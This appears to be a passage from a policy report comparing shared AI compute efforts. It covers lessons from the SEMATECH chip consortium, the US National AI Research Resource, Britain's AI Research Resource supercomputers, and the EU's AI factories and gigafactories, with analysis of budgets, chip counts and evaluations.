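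Flamm and Wang also found mistakes in Irwin and Klenow's numbers. Two sets of results had been swapped, and one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. Some of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates varied widely with the method and the choice of companies. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million estimate is therefore too uncertain to help settle whether the subsidy was worth it.

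### Who left, and what happened when the money stopped

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had moved from developing production processes to funding equipment companies. LSI Logic and Harris had joined mainly to improve their own manufacturing, so the new policy was less useful to them.

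Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms objected to the terms of membership, saying they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. GAO interviewed executives of ten non-member companies. Most of these companies had received slight benefits at best, but half of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. Cheaper membership or wider access might have helped non-members, but would also have given existing members less reason to pay.

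The government had no criteria for deciding when to stop funding SEMATECH. GAO suggested several in 1992, such as parity with Japan or a federal share that shrank every year. Congress renewed the funding instead. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, and federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that the money would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) puts total federal funding at $870 million.

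The members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the one certain finding about SEMATECH, because it shows that a substantial number of members thought it worth the money. It is better evidence than any of the regressions, but only about a consortium that already existed. DARPA said federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts believed the companies could not cooperate. DARPA had an interest in saying so because it had funded the project, but the claim is plausible, since companies may need help to start something they will later gladly pay for.

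### How much of the recovery was SEMATECH's?

American chip makers stopped losing ground to Japan while SEMATECH was operating. A 2003 review by the National Academies called the effort "key among elements in the industry's revival". Intel, which paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year, estimated that it had saved $200–300 million through better production. Others disagreed from early on, and Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called the consortium's record a warning.

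The research firm VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing Japan's lead in yield, the percentage of chips that work. In 1987 the average yield was 60 percent in the United States and 79 percent in Japan, and by 1991 the gap had shrunk to 9 points. But half of that narrowing came in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started. Irwin and Klenow thought other causes might explain most of the industry's recovery: a weaker dollar, a trade agreement that restrained Japanese competition, and the market's shift from memory chips to microprocessors. SEMATECH probably helped, especially with equipment and common standards, but nobody has shown that it saved the industry.

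### A SEMATECH for AI

Frazier, who proposed an AI version of the insurers' laboratory, has also called for a "SEMATECH for AI". In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, he argues that companies, universities and non-profits duplicate each other's work and that there is too little basic AI research, including research on evaluations. The consortium he envisions would have a narrow purpose, private money at stake and an end date, and would share its results widely.

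SEMATECH's record fits the case for shared evaluations fairly well, since its members developed common ways to test equipment. It fits the case for basic research less well because about 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Frazier also wants the government to avoid picking winners. SEMATECH left most decisions to companies, but those companies still picked GCA.

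The 1984 act would apply more directly to AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks it would probably cover AI companies that jointly design and run safety tests or exchange technical benchmarks. The act's definition of a joint venture also includes running a shared research facility. However, its guarantee of the rule of reason applies only to companies that make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify. Companies would also have to avoid sharing prices and release dates, and Felstead warns that access to a competitor's unreleased model might reveal the competitor's plans.

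Felstead doubts that the act would cover an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what members produce. He proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review. New guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker than an amendment, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

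## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free time on federally funded supercomputers and free credits from technology companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has led it since it began as a pilot in January 2024. Its planners wanted $2.6 billion over six years, but NSF has assembled it mostly from existing machines, gifts from companies and fairly small grants.

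### A $2.6 billion plan

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NSF to form a task force to work out how to build a shared resource for AI research. Its 12 members came equally from government, universities and private organisations. The task force argued that AI research increasingly needed compute and data that only well-funded companies and universities had, which limited who could do the research and which ideas they tried.

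The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) budgeted $2.25 billion for computers, data and software, $370 million for an "operating entity" to coordinate them and help users, and $30 million for outside evaluation. The task force based these sums on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Meeting the demand on that agency's machines would have cost about $1 billion for 19,000 users, or $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force also assumed that every federally funded AI researcher would use the new resource to some extent. Because chips age quickly, it wanted agencies to invest $750 million in new resources every two years and replace those resources after six years.

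It suggested running a pilot until the full system opened in its second year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the pilot, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*, but the full system did not follow. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. By then the Trump administration had endorsed NAIRR in its AI Action Plan, and NSF had asked for bids to run an operations center, which its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* calls "lean".

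### What $35 million buys

On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the job, with $35 million over five years. It will share the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists four duties for the two centers, none of which is buying chips: running a single website for applicants, coordinating the agencies and companies that supply resources, supporting and training users, and taking over suitable functions from the pilot.

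The $35 million award for the NAIRR operations center is 11 percent of the $310 million that the task force wanted for the operating entity's first five years. It comes to $7 million a year, less than the $10 million a year that the task force had budgeted for the website and technical integration alone. Comparing the award with the $2.6 billion requested for NAIRR would be misleading, because most of that money was for resources that the operations center does not have to supply.

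NSF pays for machines separately. It put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech opened in October and that will contribute to NAIRR (Georgia Tech, 2026). A bigger facility in Texas, with total funding of about $457 million, should start operating in fiscal 2027. These machines serve all of science, so only some of their time will go to AI projects. The NSF office in charge of NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, not counting the Texas facility (NSF, 2026). The task force had wanted $440 million a year for NAIRR alone, though it expected several agencies to share the cost.

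### How an allocation works

Researchers at American universities and non-profits can apply, as can some start-ups with federal grants. They don't need to be American citizens, except for a few resources, but they must work in the United States and publish their results openly. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the procedure:

1. The applicant sends a proposal of up to three pages, which explains the research and calculates how much computing it needs.
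2. At least two reviewers judge it on feasibility, readiness, the team's experience and fit with the pilot's priorities, among other things. Reviews take place about once a month.
3. A committee matches successful proposals to resources. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it.
4. The applicant hears the result within three months, waits another one to three weeks for access, and then has 12 months to use the allocation.

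A successful applicant receives computing hours, cloud credits or access to a company's model instead of money. If a good proposal needs more capacity than is available on the chosen machine, the committee moves it to another machine, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Small test projects get an answer within two weeks but last at most three months. Lecturers can also apply for their classes. Dahan and colleagues give the example of 150 students who each need a large graphics chip (GPU) for ten hours a week over two weeks, a total of 3,000 GPU-hours.

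### How much computing there is

The pilot supported 35 projects in its first round in May 2024. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects, and the San Diego center counted about 900 research teams and educators.

The computing power behind these projects probably fell. In 2024 a Georgetown University research centre estimated that the pilot's main government-funded machines had as much power as about 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. However, CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* attributes 87.5 percent of that to Summit, an older federal supercomputer that was due to close that October. The rest amounted to roughly 600 H100s. NSF then paid to add H100s to existing university machines such as Purdue's Anvil, as ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes. By January 2026 the federally supported machines included these newer chips:

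| Machine | Run by | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

The pilot also had more than a thousand older chips and some unusual machines for experiments. It shares many of these systems with other research, so the totals are upper limits.

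Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about 257 times as many as the five machines have together. Colossus, a single cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with about 100,000, or 74 times the five machines' total.

The pool is also far below the task force's target of at least 560 million GPU-hours a year for the completed system. The 1,360 chips could supply about 12 million hours a year if they ran continuously. An H100 does roughly three times as much work as the A100, a common AI chip when the task force reported, but that closes only a small part of the gap.

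Researchers ask for more than they get, but how much more is unclear. Katie Antypas, who then ran the responsible NSF office, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, or about 1.7 requests per approval. This ratio does not measure the shortage of chips, because reviewers may have rejected some weak proposals and approved teams may have received less than they wanted. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, also reports that 80 percent of partners' resources were in use. Some contributions were therefore idle while applicants went without, presumably because a team that needs chips cannot use a free software licence instead.

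### What companies give and what they get

The donors' pledges vary greatly in size and in how freely researchers can use them. These are some of the main ones, as listed by NSF:

| Donor | Pledge | Who or what it is for |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing | pilot users in general |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models | pilot users in general |
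| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours | research projects in general |
| Amazon Web Services | cloud credits | at least 20 research projects |
| OpenAI | up to $1 million in model credits | safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| Anthropic | access to its Claude model | 10 researchers on climate change |

The task force expected donors to gain recruits, research partners and knowledge of how people used their products. Donated credits can also cost a cloud company with spare machines less than their face value, and a student who learns on Microsoft's cloud may later choose it at work. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) presents the donation as part of the company's long support for academic research. The Microsoft scientist who wrote it had served on the national commission that proposed an early version of NAIRR.

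These benefits are enough to make companies contribute something, but they don't seem large enough to make companies fund a national resource. NVIDIA and Microsoft together pledged $50 million. The task force wanted $375 million a year for resources, so the two pledges would have covered about seven weeks.

Donations can steer research, most obviously when donors specify a topic, as FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* noted when the pilot began. Donors also sit on the matching committee, although applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask that the companies not see their proposals. In August 2025 the pilot added a "Deep Partnerships" track, in which companies offer to work closely with selected researchers and can set the project areas.

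Reviewers judge each proposal before donors help match it to resources, and the biggest gifts were for general use. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from government agencies and 172 had resources from industry, with some counted in both groups. A researcher whose topic interests no company can still apply for time on a federal machine. Donors probably influence research more through the kind of access they offer than through the choice of projects. A researcher with credits for OpenAI's models can study their outputs but not their internal workings, so the credits favour research that needs only the outputs.

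### When a donor stops

Three of the big cloud providers had stopped taking new projects by September 2025. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists NVIDIA's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and they were still paused in January 2026. They may have delivered all they had promised, since a pledge such as $24 million of computing runs out. Either way, new applicants cannot use these services, and NSF cannot order a company to give more.

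Such losses are not visible in NSF's count of its partners, which rose from 26 companies and non-profits in April 2025 to 28 a year later. One of the additions was Voltage Park, whose million GPU-hours equal about 114 chips running for a year, or Colossus at its original size running for ten hours.

The 12-month limit on projects gives researchers some protection, because a donor can finish supporting current projects before it withdraws. A team that wants to continue may then have to rewrite its software for another company's cloud. Federal machines also shut down, as Summit did after supplying most of the pilot's government-funded computing power. But agencies usually announce closures well in advance, and NSF could at least budget for replacements.

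### Safety research and a shared tool for opening models

*Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that AI safety came first on the pilot's original list of research priorities, ahead of cancer treatment, agriculture, manufacturing and the environment. The list in use in January 2026 starts with methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI "interpretability, security and trust". It doesn't mention safety or the environment. The administration had changed in between, so this is a mild example of the political influence that worries critics of public provision, though some of the same work continues under other names.

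The published figures do not show how much of the computing went to safety or evaluations, because NSF breaks down its allocations by scientific field and project size. OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million is the only sum on NSF's list of donations reserved for such research. The first 35 projects included work on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). In one later project described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code. In another, a Cornell team built a simulator that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots in a rope, and found that the systems did worse as the knots became more complex.

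The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University may do more for safety research than any other single project. It lets outside researchers examine and change what happens inside a large language model while it runs. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which internal values to read or alter. The fabric runs the model on its own chips, makes the changes and sends back the results. For example, the researcher might suppress one part of the model to see whether the model stops giving a certain kind of answer. The fabric's director, David Bau, co-wrote the public AI proposal by Vincent and colleagues.

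Sharing a loaded model saves a lot of hardware. Antypas describes the fabric as a tool for models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes each, a trillion parameters need 2,000 gigabytes, so a researcher would need at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model. Few university groups could justify that for occasional experiments, but many can take turns with one loaded copy. The fabric runs on DeltaAI, one of the federally supported machines. It needs a model's parameters, also called weights, so it works with models whose developers publish them. Most of the leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

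### Attempts to make NAIRR permanent

The 2020 law set up only the task force, and NSF pays for NAIRR out of its general budget. The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a legal basis. A 2023 version did not pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current House bill in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two senators from each party introduced a companion bill in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), which went to the Commerce Committee.

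The committee vote suggests that NAIRR has few open opponents. Funding is the harder problem, because even if the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to provide money each year. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF's budget by 54.7 percent, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Congress can refuse, but an agency facing such a cut can hardly plan to spend $750 million on computers every two years. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that hardware costs and the number of users are already growing faster than public investment. It recommends partnerships with other agencies and with vendors.

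### States and philanthropists

In August 2026 NSF offered about $100 million for up to ten regional "AI infrastructure hubs", and it expects to give each one $4 million to $12 million over five years. The money pays for coordination and training, while the states, universities, companies and charities in each hub must pay for all the new computing, according to Granted AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that together they could reach a scale that no federal programme could achieve alone. Whether a federal programme could match that scale depends on how much Congress is willing to spend, since the task force had designed one with $2.25 billion for resources.

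New York already had such a consortium. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, with up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from universities and private donors. Its members, which include the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University, share machines at the University at Buffalo. Empire AI is closer to a club good than NAIRR is, because it mainly serves its members. California has made less progress. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a group of experts to design a public cluster called CalCompute and report by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

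The largest recent gift came from Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. In November 2026 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois announced a $334 million grant for a machine called Garnet, due in mid-2027. The grant is more than nine times the award for NAIRR's operations center and almost as much as the task force wanted to spend on resources in a year. NCSA (2026) describes Garnet as the main machine of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which will serve researchers around the world. The member universities own and run the machines, and Illinois will reserve some of Garnet's time for its own researchers.

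In Olson's terms, the donor makes the group "privileged", because one member is willing to pay for the whole machine. Researchers do not have to wait for Congress, or for companies to agree on how to split the cost. But they depend on one family's interest in science, and nobody else has promised to replace Garnet when its chips are out of date. The gift also builds on earlier public spending. Garnet will go into a building the university opened in 2010 for an NSF supercomputer, and the center that will run it has spent forty years operating machines for researchers across the country, many of them with NSF money.

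## Britain: state-owned supercomputers for AI research

The British government bought new supercomputers for AI research, whereas the American government assembled NAIRR mostly from existing machines and donations from companies. The British machines form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which scientists, public bodies and small companies can use for free. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, fund the machines, and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge run them.

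According to techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an independent review in 2023 found that Britain was short of publicly owned compute, and the review led to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Later that year, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised at least a thirtyfold increase in the country's AI supercomputing capacity. By February 2025, the government described the first stage as a £250 million project in a contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025).

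### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The first stage paid for Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. According to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor, and Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied Isambard-AI, and Cambridge built Dawn with Intel and Dell. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the two clusters by 2030.

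Isambard-AI alone has four times as many H100-class chips as the five newer American machines in the NAIRR pilot combined. It is still small by the standards of the leading companies, with about a twentieth as many chips as xAI's Colossus had when it opened.

### Who gets the time

Most users apply through one of several routes, which differ mainly in how much time they offer:

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
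|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users and people testing their code | up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | projects in priority fields of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A Gateway award is enough to run about five chips for three months. The largest Open Access award would run 160 chips for a year. The *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for all Open Access projects to share, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year of continuous running. Projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country. Free computing time can count as a subsidy to a company, so awards must comply with subsidy law.

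The government also gives out computing time through Sovereign AI, its programme for building up British AI companies and research. In summer 2025, while Isambard-AI was still in testing, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* asked applicants to show that a lack of compute, rather than of expertise, was holding them back. That is a sensible test for a scarce machine, though it favours teams that have already had access to many chips.

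In 2023 the government also promised the taskforce that became AISI priority access to the machines, and Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that Dawn would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety". None of the routes in the table is specifically for safety research, though safety researchers can apply through the general ones. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the Open Access call favoured fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technologies. Britain changed governments between the two announcements, and the official emphasis moved from safety towards science and growth, much as it did at NAIRR.

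### What users told the evaluators

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated how the government set up AIRR and how the machines performed in their first period of operation. The government published the results in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

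London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government infrastructure project. UKRI announced the first phase in late 2023, and Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. This was fairly quick, and it is a counterexample to the worry among critics of public provision that governments buy computers too slowly.

The survey is weaker evidence about what the machines achieved, because users cannot know what would have happened without them. A start-up that developed a product on Isambard-AI might otherwise have rented chips from a cloud company and finished a little later. A survey of users also leaves out people whose applications failed and people who never applied. Those who got time have some reason to sound pleased, since it was free and they may want more. When they say the benefits outweighed the costs of access, they are counting their own costs, not the £250 million that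 taxpayers spent.

The government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends defining a clear baseline early. It also covers experimental and quasi-experimental designs, which compare people who received something with similar people who didn't. Evaluators could compare applicants who narrowly won time on AIRR with those who narrowly missed it, and count their papers and products a few years later. London Economics' study was a baseline evaluation, so a later one may be able to make this comparison.

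AIRR had enough capacity during the period London Economics studied, but the consultants warned that "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", particularly because Sovereign AI's venture fund was giving computing time to the start-ups it invests in. Once the machines are full, the government has to choose between giving time to start-ups and giving it to universities.

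### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public investment in AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. The estimate is for AI compute investments in general, not for Isambard-AI or Dawn in particular. Much of the £6 is presumably a forecast, because Isambard-AI had been open for little more than a year when the report came out, and research usually takes longer than that to pay off.

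The return on public compute depends heavily on what its users would have done without it. Suppose users of £1 of public compute produce £6 of benefits, half of which would have come about anyway on rented or university-owned chips. The public pound has then added £3. If five-sixths would have come about anyway, it has added £1, which only covers its cost. Economists can subtract this share before publishing a benefit-cost ratio, but they have to estimate it first, and a survey of satisfied users is a poor basis for the estimate.

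The £6 return is also per pound of public spending. A company that uses free computing time to develop a drug still pays for its own scientists and laboratories. Unless the economists deducted those costs from the benefits, the return to the country as a whole is lower.

Even if the £6 figure is correct, it does not show that the state had to pay. If most of the £6 goes to the start-ups that use the machines, many of them could borrow or raise money to rent chips. The argument for public funding is stronger if most of it goes to people other than the users, as in the earlier $10 million case. That is probably more often true of university projects than of start-ups' products.

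### How much compute Britain will want

DSIT hired another consultancy, Technopolis, to estimate future demand. The contract was worth £162,290 and ran for four months, according to a second notice on Contracts Finder (2025). The study's questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked organisations what computing they used and expected to need. techUK's *Call for input*, one of the invitations to take part, allowed one response per organisation or research group, so a small laboratory could count as much as a large company. Technopolis warned that users of the national facilities were probably overrepresented.

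According to Salmon's account of the results, almost half of users relied on local or private clusters, and companies used commercial clouds heavily. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use and about 15 percent of the country's demand for advanced compute. Technopolis also estimated that total demand would rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, a roughly thirtyfold increase.

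Those hours are hard to believe. An H100 running nonstop supplies 8,760 hours a year, so 33 billion hours would take nearly 3.8 million H100s, almost eleven times as many as Meta planned to own at the end of 2024. The figure for 2031 would take about 126 million H100s. At 700 watts each, they would need about 88 gigawatts, far more than Britain's peak electricity demand, though future chips will do the same work with less power.

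The 33 billion hours are also inconsistent with the 15 percent. Fifteen percent of that total is about 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together could have supplied at most 57 million, and Britain has no other national machines that could come close to making up the difference. The 15 percent may be a share of survey responses, or the total may be wrong or include something much broader, such as foreign data centres that run chatbots for British users. In July 2025 the government had expected demand to grow only 5.7-fold by 2035, which is another reason not to plan around any single forecast.

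Technopolis also looked at five years of research publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. It concluded that demand for compute would spread across many fields. That may be true, but some research that mentions AI, such as an article about AI and copyright, uses no GPU time.

Researchers will want more computing power than AIRR has. Because AIRR is free to use, though, their demand is a poor measure of its value. If universities had to pay even a small part of the cost, they would ask for less, and the government would learn which projects they valued most. But a price would also keep out some of the researchers whom AIRR is supposed to help.

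### The Edinburgh machine

In 2023 the Conservative government also promised to build an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. Labour won the July 2024 election and the following month shelved £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding AIRR, saying its predecessor had announced the projects without setting aside the money. Salmon describes long arguments between the two parties over whether the funding had existed.

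In June 2025 the same Labour government restored the Edinburgh project, with up to £750 million in funding. The machine is for all of science and is separate from AIRR. The cancellation delayed the project by almost a year, during which researchers and suppliers could not know whether it would return.

Isambard-AI and Dawn survived the change of government, probably because ministers save much less by abandoning a machine they have mostly paid for than by cancelling one that nobody has built. A change of government is therefore a greater risk to planned machines than to existing ones. NAIRR's users face a similar risk from donors, but a government at least has to defend a cancellation in public, and supporters of the Edinburgh supercomputer got its cancellation reversed.

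### Twenty times bigger by 2030

In January 2025, five months after shelving the earlier expansion, the government responded to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by accepting a new target, to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. DSIT (2026) puts the budget at more than £1 billion. Together with the money for Edinburgh, this makes up most of the about £2 billion for public compute. By comparison, the *UK Compute Roadmap*, the government's plan of July 2025, reports that private companies had invested £44 billion in British AI data centres in a single year. Companies were clearly willing to build compute in Britain without the state, but they built it for customers who could pay.

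The government considered sharing the work with companies. In *Expanding the AI Research Resource* (2025), it asked them what they could supply and what role partnerships might play.

The first big addition is Zenith, which Cambridge designed and runs and which AMD and Dell helped build, according to the University of Cambridge's *DSIT minister attends launch Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer*. In January 2026 DSIT announced £36 million to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold.

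As a rough measure, suppose each of Dawn's Intel chips counts as much as one of Isambard-AI's. AIRR's two original machines then had 6,472 chips, and a sixfold increase at Cambridge raises the total to the equivalent of 11,592, or 1.8 times the original. The true increase is probably smaller, because Isambard-AI's chips are stronger for most AI work. AIRR's target on this measure is about 129,000 chips, somewhat more than Colossus had when it opened in 2024.

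The budget may still be enough, since £1 billion would buy roughly the necessary capacity at the price of the Cambridge upgrade. But Cambridge already had a site and staff, so new sites may cost much more. The government plans another machine, which the prime minister announced at London Tech Week 2026, and has invited potential hosts to express interest (*Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*). With about four years left, most of the promised increase depends on machines that don't exist yet.

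### How quickly the machines age

In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn the 92nd, according to the TOP500 list that London Economics used. A year later Salmon found them at 15th and 117th. They fell because other countries and companies had built faster machines. The list is also an imperfect guide to AI work, because it ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations with high precision, which training an AI model doesn't require. Many companies never submit their biggest AI clusters, so Isambard-AI and Dawn rank lower among all AI computers than the list suggests.

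Researchers care more about whether a machine can run the models they want to study than about its rank. By that standard Isambard-AI is still very useful, but Dawn soon looked small. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, told Parliament that in July 2024 neither machine was fully operational (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) page still listed Dawn on August 25, 2026, but by November it listed Zenith instead. Dawn was therefore fully in service as a national machine for less than two and a half years. It supported more than 350 projects in that time, according to HTN, a health technology news site. London Economics' evaluation of the two machines came out after Zenith had replaced Dawn.

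Replacing a supercomputer early can make sense because chips improve so fast. £36 million, about a seventh of what the whole first stage cost, could pay for a machine six times as powerful as Dawn. Keeping Dawn would have meant using electricity, floor space and staff time for much less computing. But users may have to change code tuned for Dawn's Intel chips before it runs well on AMD's.

Replacing old machines also uses money that could pay for expansion. NAIRR's planners assumed that agencies would replace their machines after six years. On that schedule, Isambard-AI would be due for replacement around 2031, just after the deadline for the twentyfold increase. If it ages as fast as Dawn did, some of the £1 billion will have to be spent on replacing it.

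## The European Union: AI factories and gigafactories

Britain pays for its own AI supercomputers, but most EU countries share the cost of theirs with each other and with the EU. They do this through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body founded in 2018. EuroHPC has two AI programmes. An AI factory is a public supercomputer with staff who help small companies and researchers use it. A gigafactory will be a much larger, mostly privately financed data centre from which governments promise to buy computing time. By early December 2026 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories and no gigafactories.

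### How EuroHPC pools money

The European Commission, 38 countries and three industry associations sit on EuroHPC's governing board, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The participating countries match the EU's contributions, much as the American government matched contributions from SEMATECH's members.

EuroHPC owns the most powerful of its supercomputers, and a national computing centre houses and runs each one. The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and gets a proportional share of the computing time, which EuroHPC allocates to applicants from across Europe. The host country and its partners get the rest. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC allocates half of the time, and the countries that helped pay for it divide the other half according to their contributions. This limits free riding, because researchers from a country that paid nothing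 can compete only for EuroHPC's half.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, compared what each group had contributed by the end of 2024 with its target for 2021 to 2027:

| Members | Target | Contributed | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €3,151 million | €915 million | 29% |
| Participating countries | €2,989 million | €140 million | 5% |
| Private members | €900 million | €2.8 million | 0.3% |

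The countries' figure is too low because it omits money they paid directly to contractors. The private members' figure is accurate but mostly reflects EuroHPC's rules. Private members may not take part in investments such as buying supercomputers, which make up about 70 percent of EuroHPC's activities. They can contribute only to one small class of research grants, and the auditors have criticised this arrangement every year since 2021. The €2.8 million is therefore poor evidence of whether companies would pay for shared machines if the rules allowed it.

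### The 19 AI factories

EuroHPC chose the first seven AI factories in December 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* puts their cost at €1.5 billion, shared between the EU and the participating countries. Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden were to get new machines by the end of 2026, Spain was to upgrade an existing one, and Greece was to build its factory around a supercomputer it had already planned. EuroHPC chose six more in early 2025, in France, Germany, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia (ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France*). In October 2025 it added six more, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

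The 19 factories are in 16 countries and represent a €2.6 billion investment. Another 13 places have "antennas", smaller centres that connect local users to a factory's computer elsewhere. Start-ups and small companies get free help from the factories' staff and usually free computing time.

The number of factories overstates how much new computing power is running, because a factory can start by helping users on an older machine while it waits for a new one. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports that 12 supercomputers had been deployed by July 2026, but that EuroHPC JU was still "overseeing the implementation" of the 19 factories. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, is equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips, more than four times the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI.

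EuroHPC cancelled or postponed other planned investments to pay for the first seven factories. The auditors also found that it was understaffed. At the end of 2024 it had 40 people to manage about €7 billion, and 14 posts were vacant. It had paid advances to a supplier in financial trouble, and estimated that this could cost it up to €88.4 million.

### Seven gigafactories, none chosen yet

The EU wants up to seven gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) requires each medium site to open with computing power equal to at least 25,000 H100s and to reach 75,000 later. A large site must start with 40,000 and reach 100,000. All seven together would have at least 220,000 at first and 600,000 after expansion. Each expanded large site would at least match the size of xAI's Colossus when it opened in 2024.

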